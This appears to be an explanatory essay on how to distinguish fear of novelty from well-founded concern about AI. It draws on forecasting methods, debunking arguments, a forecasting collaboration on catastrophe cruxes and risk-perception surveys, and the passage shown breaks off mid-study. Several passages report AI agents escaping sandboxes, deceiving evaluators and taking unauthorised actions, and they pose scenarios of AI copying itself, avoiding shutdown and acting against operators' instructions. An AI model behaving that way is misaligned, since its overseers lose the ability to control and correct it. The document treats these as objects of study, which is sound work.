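# How to tell fear of the new from well-founded worry about AI

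## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Worries about artificial intelligence (AI) range from lost jobs to human extinction. People answer nearly all of them by saying that every new technology has been feared and the fears mostly came to nothing. A government that acts on an unfounded worry wastes money and holds back something useful, but one that wrongly accepts this answer ignores a real danger because earlier, quite different dangers turned out to be imaginary. Forecasters and policymakers therefore need a way to tell whether a particular worry about AI comes from unfamiliarity or has good grounds. The same method must also test whether calm about AI is justified, because calm can be a habit that has little to do with evidence.

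### The dispute

Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, gives the bluntest version of the case for calm, which is that every new technology in history has brought a needless existential panic. He cites 1940s newspapers that described the first electronic computers as a controlled monster that might soon be in control. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, collects cases from music, where people feared that albums would make live shows redundant and that radio would destroy the record industry. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, concludes that technology makes lives better.

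Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, extends the comparison from past fears of gadgets to past fears of catastrophe. After the First World War, prominent people declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and in Mueller's view AI is the remaining threat for them to warn about.

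On the other side, Scott Alexander points out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that people worried too little about tobacco, lead in gasoline and the painkiller OxyContin until each had hurt a great many people. He was responding to an argument that people once feared coffee, coffee proved safe, and so AI will be safe too. Even the coffee example is shaky, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise revolutions in them. Alexander admits that his own side, which worries about AI, also argues from single examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one, but that shows only that one confident denial was wrong.

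An example that someone searched for is almost useless as evidence, because a search through history will find both panics and ignored dangers. The list of panics would be useful only if someone had shown that panics are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

### Fear and grounds

Novelty fear is worry that people feel because a thing is new or unfamiliar, and would feel whether or not it was dangerous. Warranted concern is worry in proportion to the evidence about how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

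A worry about AI can be both fear of the new and well-founded, because the first term describes what produces the worry and the second describes how well it fits the evidence. Suppose a patient refuses a new drug simply because it is new, in the same week that a trial finds that the drug damages the liver. She is right to refuse, even though she would have been just as afraid if the trial had gone well. Her neighbour, who calmly takes the drug because the box looks familiar, is making a mistake.

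*Technology panic* means widespread alarm about a new technology that later evidence did not bear out. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* opposes scare tactics, but it grants that using such a label does not make the technology harmless. Only later evidence can show whether the label is right, so anyone who applies it to AI today has assumed the answer.

### What the origin of a belief proves

Much of the case against worrying about AI concerns where the worry came from. A recent example is Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), whose theme is that stories of AI systems that want to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about humans than about language models, the systems behind chatbots. That may be true, but even if people could have got the stories from old films, the systems could still manipulate people, and only studying the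 systems would settle whether they do.

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin alone. The philosopher Maarten Boudry illustrates it with the argument that smoking bans are suspect because Nazi Germany had one. The evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and researchers would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. *The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since established the structure, so the dream no longer matters to whether we should believe it.

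The origin of a belief is not always irrelevant, though. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, observes that origins can support a belief more easily than they can refute it. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat because she is looking at it from a few feet away in daylight, that is a good reason to accept her belief. If she got the belief from a magic eight-ball, we learn only that her method was haphazard, since an eight-ball answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. We can conclude that a belief is false from its origin only if the method that produced it is wrong much more often than right. Klement calls such methods anti-reliable and thinks they are rare. His example is a teenager determined to disagree with his parents about everything.

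*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, takes a bolder view. Humans readily sense an agent behind rustling leaves, and some researchers explain belief in gods as a by-product of that tendency. People usually add that this explanation leaves open whether God exists, but the post treats that as politeness. The post has a point, since someone whose only reason for believing in a presence in the room was an eerie feeling has no reason left once she learns what produced the feeling. The smoking case differs because there is plenty of other evidence.

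Philosophers call an argument of this kind debunking. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021) set out its steps in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*. If some factor substantially influences a judgment, and a judgment under that sort of influence is to that extent unreliable, then nobody should rely on the judgment without independent confirmation. In one of their examples, people watched the same video of a young child having a finger pricked for blood. Those who were told the child was Samuel rated the pain higher than those who were told it was Samantha. The ratings therefore lose much of their weight, but this doesn't show how much pain the child felt. A nurse would have to look for other signs.

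Debunking can also fail. Earp and colleagues describe a suspicion that laypeople distinguish killing from letting die the way they do because they know little medicine. When researchers checked, doctors and medical students drew the line in much the same place. The claim that someone fears AI only because it is unfamiliar is also empirical, and it may be false.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) considers how much a person should lower her confidence when she learns that something irrelevant may have shaped her view. She imagines a volunteer who reads some data on pet therapy for ill and elderly patients and finds it compelling. The experimenters then tell the volunteer that they used subliminal cues to push half the participants towards that reading, but not whether she was one of them. She cannot argue that pet therapy plainly works and so she must have been in the half that was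 not pushed, because her judgment about pet therapy is what is in doubt. Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. The mere possibility of bias is not such a reason. So a person worried about AI should lower her confidence very little on hearing that humans tend to fear new things, but a good deal if she finds evidence that her own worry varies with how unfamiliar things are to her.

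Philosophers still disagree about whether evidence that your reasoning may be impaired should change what you believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving pilots feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such sums right only half the time. Some philosophers hold that she should now doubt that she has enough fuel. Others reply that the gauge readings haven't changed, so she should go on believing what they support. But a colleague on the ground who sees the same readings has no reason to doubt his own arithmetic, and a policymaker, unlike Aisha, can usually find someone in a similar position to check the evidence.

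When a feeling is found to come from bias, it no longer counts as evidence. The other evidence still counts, though someone without the bias may need to reassess it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that when an influence on a belief is worrying but not damning, it can give a person reason to act on that worry without giving up the belief. For a forecaster, the obvious way to do this is to check the belief against the evidence.

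People do not apply these ideas evenly. In an experiment in *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, participants were more sceptical of explanations that traced their own beliefs to abnormal functioning, and less sceptical when such explanations concerned opposing beliefs. Every charge of bias in the AI dispute can also be met with the opposite charge. People may worry too much about new things, but they also tend to ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix, so naming one tendency does not show which is affecting their judgment.

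### Four ways it can turn out

A warning may be correct or not, and people may heed it or not, which gives four possible results.

| | The harm would come if nobody acted | The harm would not come |
|---|---|---|
| **People heed the warning** | Justified worry | False alarm |
| **People ignore it or act too late** | Missed warning | Justified calm |

A warning about what would happen if nobody acted can be well founded even if the harm never comes. Mueller treats people who predicted nuclear war as failed alarmists because no such war came. But he also agrees with a newspaper editorial that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented nuclear war, Morgenthau was wrong that nothing could be done, but the warnings about nuclear weapons were not false alarms.

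A single outcome also doesn't show whether a worry was in proportion to the evidence. Buying fire insurance isn't foolish just because the house doesn't burn down. Mueller jokes that people who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be able to boast, if humanity survives, that they were 90 percent right. But survival alone wouldn't show whether 10 percent was a good estimate. Judging that takes many forecasts, so it helps to have a forecaster's record on smaller and earlier questions.

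### Kitchens and smoke detectors

Suppose a builder promises a family a new kitchen in six weeks. The family can judge that promise by the details of the job, such as the plans, the orders and the builder's diary. Forecasters call this the inside view. Or the family can ask ten neighbours how their own kitchens went, and learn that seven ran late. This is the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases. The ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that turned out a given way, which here is the seven in ten that ran late.

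Deciding which past cases count as similar is the hard part, and it is very hard with AI. An essayist for the Social Science Research Council sets "AI doomers" beside a list of more than 200 dated predictions of the apocalypse, most of them religious. The base rate for that class is zero, and it could hardly be otherwise, since nobody would survive to record a fulfilled prediction. Predictions of mass death short of extinction have come true more often, and Alexander cites the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A class of feared technologies would give a different base rate again.

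A base rate is a starting point, and fresh evidence should move it. How far depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the worry is true than if it is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{worry true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{worry false})}$$

Suppose a smoke detector sounds on 95 of every 100 nights with a fire and on 1 of every 100 nights without one. The ratio of these rates is 95, so the family should get out of bed when it sounds. If the detector is moved above the toaster and sounds on 60 of every 100 nights whether or not there is a fire, the ratio is 1. Neither the alarm nor its silence then changes the probability of a fire, and the house still burns down as often as any other.

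Public alarm may be a detector of this sort. If Kitson is right that people panic over every new technology, then they panicked over the dangerous ones too, and the panic has a likelihood ratio of 1. On that premise, the panic over AI is no evidence that AI is safe. People would have to rely on the base rate and whatever else they know about AI. If harmful technologies are rare, the calm side can fairly say that most such fears prove false, and fear of the new would then be anti-reliable in Klement's sense. But that argument would depend entirely on harm being rare, which somebody has to check by counting cases. Different alarms can also have different likelihood ratios. Alarm among engineers who have tested a system may be much better evidence than alarm among people who have read a headline about it.

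### Five different worries

"AI is dangerous" can mean at least five things. The first is misuse, where people use AI to do harm on purpose, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a weapon. The second is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot stop or correct it. The third is job loss. The fourth is false information, which is convincing but untrue text, images or voices, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. The fifth is harm to users, such as when a chatbot gives a sick person bad advice or reinforces someone's delusion.

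Each worry about AI has to be judged separately. Borella (2026) calls false information a major problem, since people have already used fabricated content in elections and financial fraud and have submitted invented citations to courts. He is less definite about job loss. He grants that the concern has some merit but thinks people poorly understand what form the loss would take, and he expects AI to change the nature of work, as the industrial revolution did, without ending it. The kind of evidence also differs from one worry to the next. False information is already here, so the dispute is about its scale. Job loss can be compared with the long record of what earlier machines did to work. Loss of control to a system more capable than its operators has no close precedent, so the outside view (judging from similar past cases) helps less and the inside view (reasoning about the system itself)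 matters more.

### The order of the work

To assess one of these worries, a forecaster first restates it as a claim that somebody could check, with a date and a measure. The forecaster then tests whether people's views, worried or calm, come from unfamiliarity or from status quo bias, the habit of judging an option better than it is because it keeps things as they are. These tests come before the history because people with strong feelings tend to pick the past cases that support them. Next, the forecaster compares the worry with past fears about technology, counts the false alarms and missed warnings about health and the environment, and scores earlier predictions about AI. This record is useful only to the extent that AI resembles the past cases, so the forecaster also has to judge how much the differences matter. Finally, the forecaster combines the base rate and the likelihood ratios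 into a probability, which a policymaker can compare with an action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking.

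## Stating the worry as a claim that can be checked

A worry about AI can be checked if it predicts a specific event, such as an AI system shutting down a national payment network before 2030. Someone who says only that AI frightens her is describing a feeling, which no event could prove wrong. To turn that feeling into a claim that can be checked, a forecaster has to say who or what would cause harm, how, how much, by what date and with what probability.

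The agent is whoever or whatever does the harm. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a bank, catching the criminal may solve the problem. If the bank's own AI system moves money that its operators told it to leave alone, the operators need better controls. It is safest to describe the agent by its conduct, because people can check whether a system did something its operators had forbidden without deciding whether software can rebel. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because it treats software as a person, but the article also counts three major incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that engineers use for testing.

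The causal path is the series of events that leads from the present to the harm, and people can watch for those events before the harm arrives. Policymakers need to know the size of the harm to judge how much a precaution could be worth. The claim needs a date because otherwise a worried person can always answer that the harm hasn't come yet. It also needs a probability, since "AI could cause a disaster" could mean one chance in a million or nine in ten.

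A vague fear usually includes a terrible outcome and something that causes it, but not how it would happen, when, or how likely it is. Vague calm lacks the same details. For example, "People have always adapted" doesn't specify how long adapting takes or how much damage comes first. A calm person should therefore put a probability on the same written claim as a worried one, so that the outcome gives some evidence of whose estimate was better.

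### The $100 billion example

The running example is the loss-of-control claim that an AI system acting against its operators' instructions will cause at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2030.

Some of these words need definitions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined similar terms for forecasting questions about AI disasters. They counted economic damage of the kind that appears in lists of the costliest disasters, but not falls in a company's market value. The $100 billion claim can use the same rule. The researchers also counted disasters that terrorists could cause only with the help of advanced AI. The $100 billion claim excludes those because the system would be doing what its operators wanted.

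"Against its operators' instructions" also needs a precise definition. Suppose a company tells an agent to attack a practice network, but a wrong setting connects the agent to the internet, and it attacks a real hospital. The claim should cover this case only if the company had told the agent to stay inside the practice network. People should agree on how to treat such cases now, while nobody knows which side the decision will favour.

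The most obvious path to the damage has five steps.

| Step | What should raise the probability | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators give AI systems control over valuable things, such as payment networks or widely used software | More companies let agents act there without human approval | Companies or regulators insist on approval |
| A system acts against its instructions | Incidents become more common for the same amount of use | Incidents become rarer as use grows |
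| The operators fail to stop it in time | Outsiders discover incidents before the operators do | Operators catch nearly all planted test cases within minutes |
| The harm spreads to many organisations | One incident disrupts several companies | Each incident stays within one company |
| Losses reach $100 billion before anyone can repair the damage | The costliest incident each year is larger than the last | Victims restore their systems from backups within hours |

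The second step has already happened on a small scale. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. In September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as patterns across the industry. Such incidents should raise the probability most for people who had thought that agents would not do this. The later steps are now more uncertain than this one.

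### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after experts and forecasters had failed to persuade each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments). The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are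 in general.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts barely changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited new policy attention to AI as the reason. Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them, and only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had changed, while 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

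The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of the catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe given a "yes". The probability of catastrophe given a "no" then follows from

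$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

where $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is a "yes". Suppose Alice puts the catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that if it does, the catastrophe becomes 28% likely. To be consistent, she must drop to 15.7% if it does not.

Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much the answer should improve a person's forecast on average:

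$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\,P(U)\big)$$

$$D(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $D$ measures how far the new probability $p$ is from the old one $q$. Alice's question is worth about 2% as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. A question about a dramatic event can score lower if the event is very unlikely. The sceptics would have raised their forecast to 1.3% if AI caused two large disasters, the second much worse than the first, but they thought the chance of that was only 0.25%.

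The table gives the median answers to five of the questions, with the concerned group first in each pair.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | 22% / 0.10% |
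| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

Different people can supply the medians within a row, so the figures do not always fit the equation.

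The question about copying and avoiding shutdown was the best at bringing the groups together. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would judge the answer. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Even so, it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or roughly one percentage point. In that pair, the sceptic put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If METR didn't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both participants thought METR was more likely not to find them, so most of the expected agreement would come from several years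 passing without the danger appearing.

Other questions would change only one side's forecasts. If alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, became much less worried, the concerned group would also worry less, but most sceptics would not change their forecasts. Learning the answer would be expected to widen a typical pair's disagreement by about 10%. The sceptics were most interested in whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Faster economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of AI's power, made no difference to the median member of either group.

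Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that better questions may exist, but the sceptics' forecasts were so low that the sceptics could not expect to change them much on average. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that alone would make her present forecast higher than 0.1%.

The mathematics question has since been answered "yes". In November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely, although the sceptics had given it twice the probability that the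 other group did. By their own earlier estimates, the result should hardly change either group's view of the catastrophe. Most of the other questions run until 2030. The agent incidents of 2026 are relevant to the METR question, but the answer is "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that AI systems have all three abilities outside the laboratory.

The question about $10 billion of damage is the closest to the $100 billion example, but its probabilities don't apply directly. The example is less likely because it requires ten times the damage and a system that disobeys, though allowing the damage to build up over more than three days makes it somewhat more likely.

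Much of the remaining disagreement was about how extinction could happen. Sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and that long chains of events seldom happen. Concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' reasoning suits the $100 billion claim better, since all five steps have to happen. But the steps are not independent, because a system able to get round its instructions may also be good at avoiding detection. The damage could also come about in ways that nobody has written down.

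### Worries without a clear date

Some harms happen gradually. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer regain control of those decisions. This is hard to measure, but that doesn't make it unlikely. Someone slowly going deaf can't name the day it began, but a yearly hearing test will show the loss.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three sceptics answered "never". So people can put a date even on this worry, but it is less clear what event they have in mind. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered whether the question covered people who follow AI advisers that really serve their interests, or people who gradually turn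 themselves into artificial intelligences. Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

Part of the groups' disagreement about harm was also about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. For the years before 2100, the concerned group gave 35% and the sceptics gave 7.6%.

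Yearly measurements could help check the worry that people will slowly lose influence to AI. A government could record how often officials overturn an AI system's decision about a benefit claim. It could also find out whether a hospital can still run for a week with its AI systems switched off. If such measures held steady for ten years while AI use grew, the worry should weaken. The measures could still miss a loss of influence, because officials might keep overturning a few decisions while no longer understanding the rest. The forecaster should therefore keep the original worry on record next to the measures.

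Sometimes the evidence is too thin for a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes techniques that keep ignorance separate from chance. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. A forecaster can likewise give one figure for the risk that the evidence already supports and a higher one for the risk that it cannot rule out. If the two are far apart, a policymaker should not treat the lower figure as the risk.

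### Claims that cannot fail and dates that move

A written claim is still useless if the person who holds it would count every result in its favour. Suppose a worried person says that sabotage by an AI system proves the danger, and that good behaviour proves the system is hiding its intentions. The equation that Alice used rules this out. If sabotage would make the worried person think danger more likely, its absence has to make them think it less likely, even if only slightly. A calm person makes the same mistake by saying that small accidents show the safeguards are working and that any large accident would really be human error.

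A forecast can also be so extreme that evidence hardly affects it. One sceptic began the collaboration with a probability of one in a billion. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise that only to about one in a million.

People should also write down in advance whether a result would strengthen or weaken the worry. Ten participants thought catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four thought such growth would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The same group can also change its mind. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe started at 25%. After ten minutes' thought, their median was 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters, but after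 about an hour it was 17%, apparently because some expected early disasters to provoke a strong response.

People can also avoid being wrong by moving the date. Suppose someone gives the $100 billion disaster a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance by the end of 2040. If 2030 ends without it, her figure for 2040 should fall to 60% unless she has learned something else. That is the 30% she had put on the later decade, divided by the 50% that remains. She may have good reasons to choose a later date, but she should first record how the old forecast turned out. The same goes for someone who said that AI would deserve attention once it proved a famous theorem, and who now asks for something harder.

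## Testing whether unfamiliarity drives the worry

Unfamiliarity is only one reason a risk feels large. People also fear a hazard because it could kill many of them at once or because they cannot control it, and those fears may last long after the hazard has stopped being new. A test for fear of the new has to separate unfamiliarity from these other causes.

### Dread and unknown risk

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations and nuclear power. The participants were students, members of the League of Women Voters and the Active Club, and experts on risk. As *Rating the Risks* explains, each person ranked the activities, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that a score of 200 meant 20 times the risk. The students and the League members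 put nuclear power at the top. The experts thought it much less risky but rated surgery and X-rays as more dangerous than the other groups did.

The experts' scores closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year, but laypeople's scores followed them only loosely. To find out what else affected the scores, the researchers had everyone rate the 30 activities on nine scales. Some scales were about how bad the harm would be, such as whether it was usually fatal, killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and was something people could think about calmly. Others were about how well people knew the hazard, such as whether it was new or old and whether scientists understood it.

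Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, which replaces a set of correlated ratings with a few underlying ones. They found that two factors could summarize all nine scales. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) calls them dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. It scores high on unknown risk if it seems new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of nearly every scale.

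Fear of the new falls under unknown risk, but dread accounted for most of the perceived risk. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and deadliness and their guesses at the number of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, whereas the official Reactor Safety Study put the immediate deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300. These respondents overestimated the size of a disaster, and they might have done so just as readily if nuclear power had been around for centuries.

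More recent data make the two factors harder to separate. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on the same nine scales. Two components again accounted for almost 80% of the variation, but the first accounted for most of that and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought something was. Newness was at least as closely associated with this first component, which also captured dread, as with the second. So when people rate something as both new and frightening, the ratings alone can't show which one makes them worry.

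Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital threats, including AI, malware and phishing. The workers rated AI the least familiar and most uncertain of the seven, and this held for people with quite different levels of expertise. So it is reasonable to suspect that some worry about AI is fear of the new. But "unknown" can mean either that a hazard is new to the person answering or that scientists don't understand it, and scientists' lack of understanding is a good reason to be unsure how large the danger is.

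Ratings of risk also don't measure how likely people think a harm is. According to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people valued AI more when they saw more benefit in it (a coefficient of 0.710) and less when they saw more risk (−0.504), but how much they valued it was not related to how likely they thought the outcomes were. A forecaster who wants to know whether people expect a harm has to ask them for its probability.

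### What the test predicts

If a worry is novelty fear, it should fall as people use the technology, study it and get used to it. Warranted concern should change only when the evidence does. A rough equation shows what this requires of a study:

$$W = nU + eE + d$$

Here $W$ is how worried a person is, $U$ is how unfamiliar the technology is to her, $E$ is the strength of the evidence of harm as she understands it, and $d$ is her general tendency to worry. The numbers $n$ and $e$ say how much unfamiliarity and evidence count with her, so $nU$ is her novelty fear. If researchers question the same person twice, her general tendency to worry cancels out:

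$$\Delta W = n\,\Delta U + e\,\Delta E$$

To measure $n$, researchers would have to make the technology more familiar to her without changing what she knows about its dangers. That is difficult because people usually learn about a technology as they get used to it.

| What happens to the person | Worry from novelty | Worry from evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She gets used to the technology but learns nothing about the harm | Falls | Stays the same |
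| She learns that the harm is more likely than she thought | Falls | Rises |
| She learns that the harm is less likely than she thought | Falls | Falls |

The first row gives the clearest test. Suppose a bank clerk uses an AI assistant every day for a year to draft letters. She gets used to it, but she never sees what such a system does when it controls money and an instruction blocks what it is trying to do. If her estimate of the probability of the $100 billion disaster halves over that year, and she has read nothing new about it, the most likely cause is that AI no longer feels strange to her. In the second row, worry that rises overall must come from something other than novelty. In the third row, both kinds of worry fall, so a fall doesn't distinguish them.

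The test can show that a worry comes from unfamiliarity, but the worry may still be correct. For example, a patient might refuse a drug because it is new, when the drug would have damaged her liver.

### Surveys of familiarity and worry

Some surveys are consistent with the idea that people fear AI because it is new to them. *Who fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* introduces a scale of fear of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and reports testing it on 303 people. Those who used such systems more and knew them better were less afraid. *Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) reports an online experiment with 1,800 people about the danger that AI will make it hard to tell real content from fake. People less familiar with generative AI were more afraid. Political content made with AI also raised people's sense of the risk, especially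 among those who knew little about AI.

A much larger study found nearly the opposite for digital technology in general. It used answers that nearly 50,000 people in 30 countries gave between 2020 and 2022. According to Scimex's *Tech savvy people have the most concerns about technology*, people with more digital skill worried more about privacy, misinformation and interruptions to their home life, but only if they used digital technology on most days. The researchers measured skill by familiarity with things like advanced internet searches and PDFs, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI.

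The two patterns can occur in the same people. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) asked a representative panel of 3,915 Dutch adults how familiar they were with generative AI, ChatGPT, deepfakes, algorithms and chatbots, and whether more automated decision-making in healthcare would be helpful, risky or fairer. On a scale from 1 to 7, answers averaged 4.82 for risky and 3.51 for helpful.

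People who were more familiar with AI thought automated decisions would be more helpful (a standardised coefficient of 0.184) and also more risky (0.068). The effect on risk is tiny. A person who was one standard deviation more familiar with AI would rate the risk about 0.1 points higher on the seven-point scale. But people who asked chatbots about their health saw less risk (−0.106). Someone who knows what a deepfake is has heard of at least one way AI can do harm, while someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has mostly seen it give plausible answers. Westerbeek and colleagues used only one question for each opinion. They also questioned everyone at one time, so the less worried may simply have been readier to try a chatbot.

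Another way to run the test is to look at experts, who are already used to the technology. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got answers from 111 people with experience or advanced training in AI. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well.

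The experts least concerned about AI risk knew the least about AI safety concepts. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Answers differed more on whether people can always turn off an AI system that misbehaves. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others.

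Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. That is possible, but about 9% of his sample worked in AI safety. They would know these ideas from their jobs, and many may have chosen those jobs because they were already worried. Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance too.

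Field also tried changing what experts knew. He gave each expert one of four passages at random, three warning about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so he could have detected only a large effect.

### The Harvard audience

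In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the same people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. In both surveys, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went on largely unimpeded.

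About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them. The average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the 89 moved up, 7% moved down and the rest stayed in the same range.

| How much people had heard about the topic before | Number of people | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
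| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

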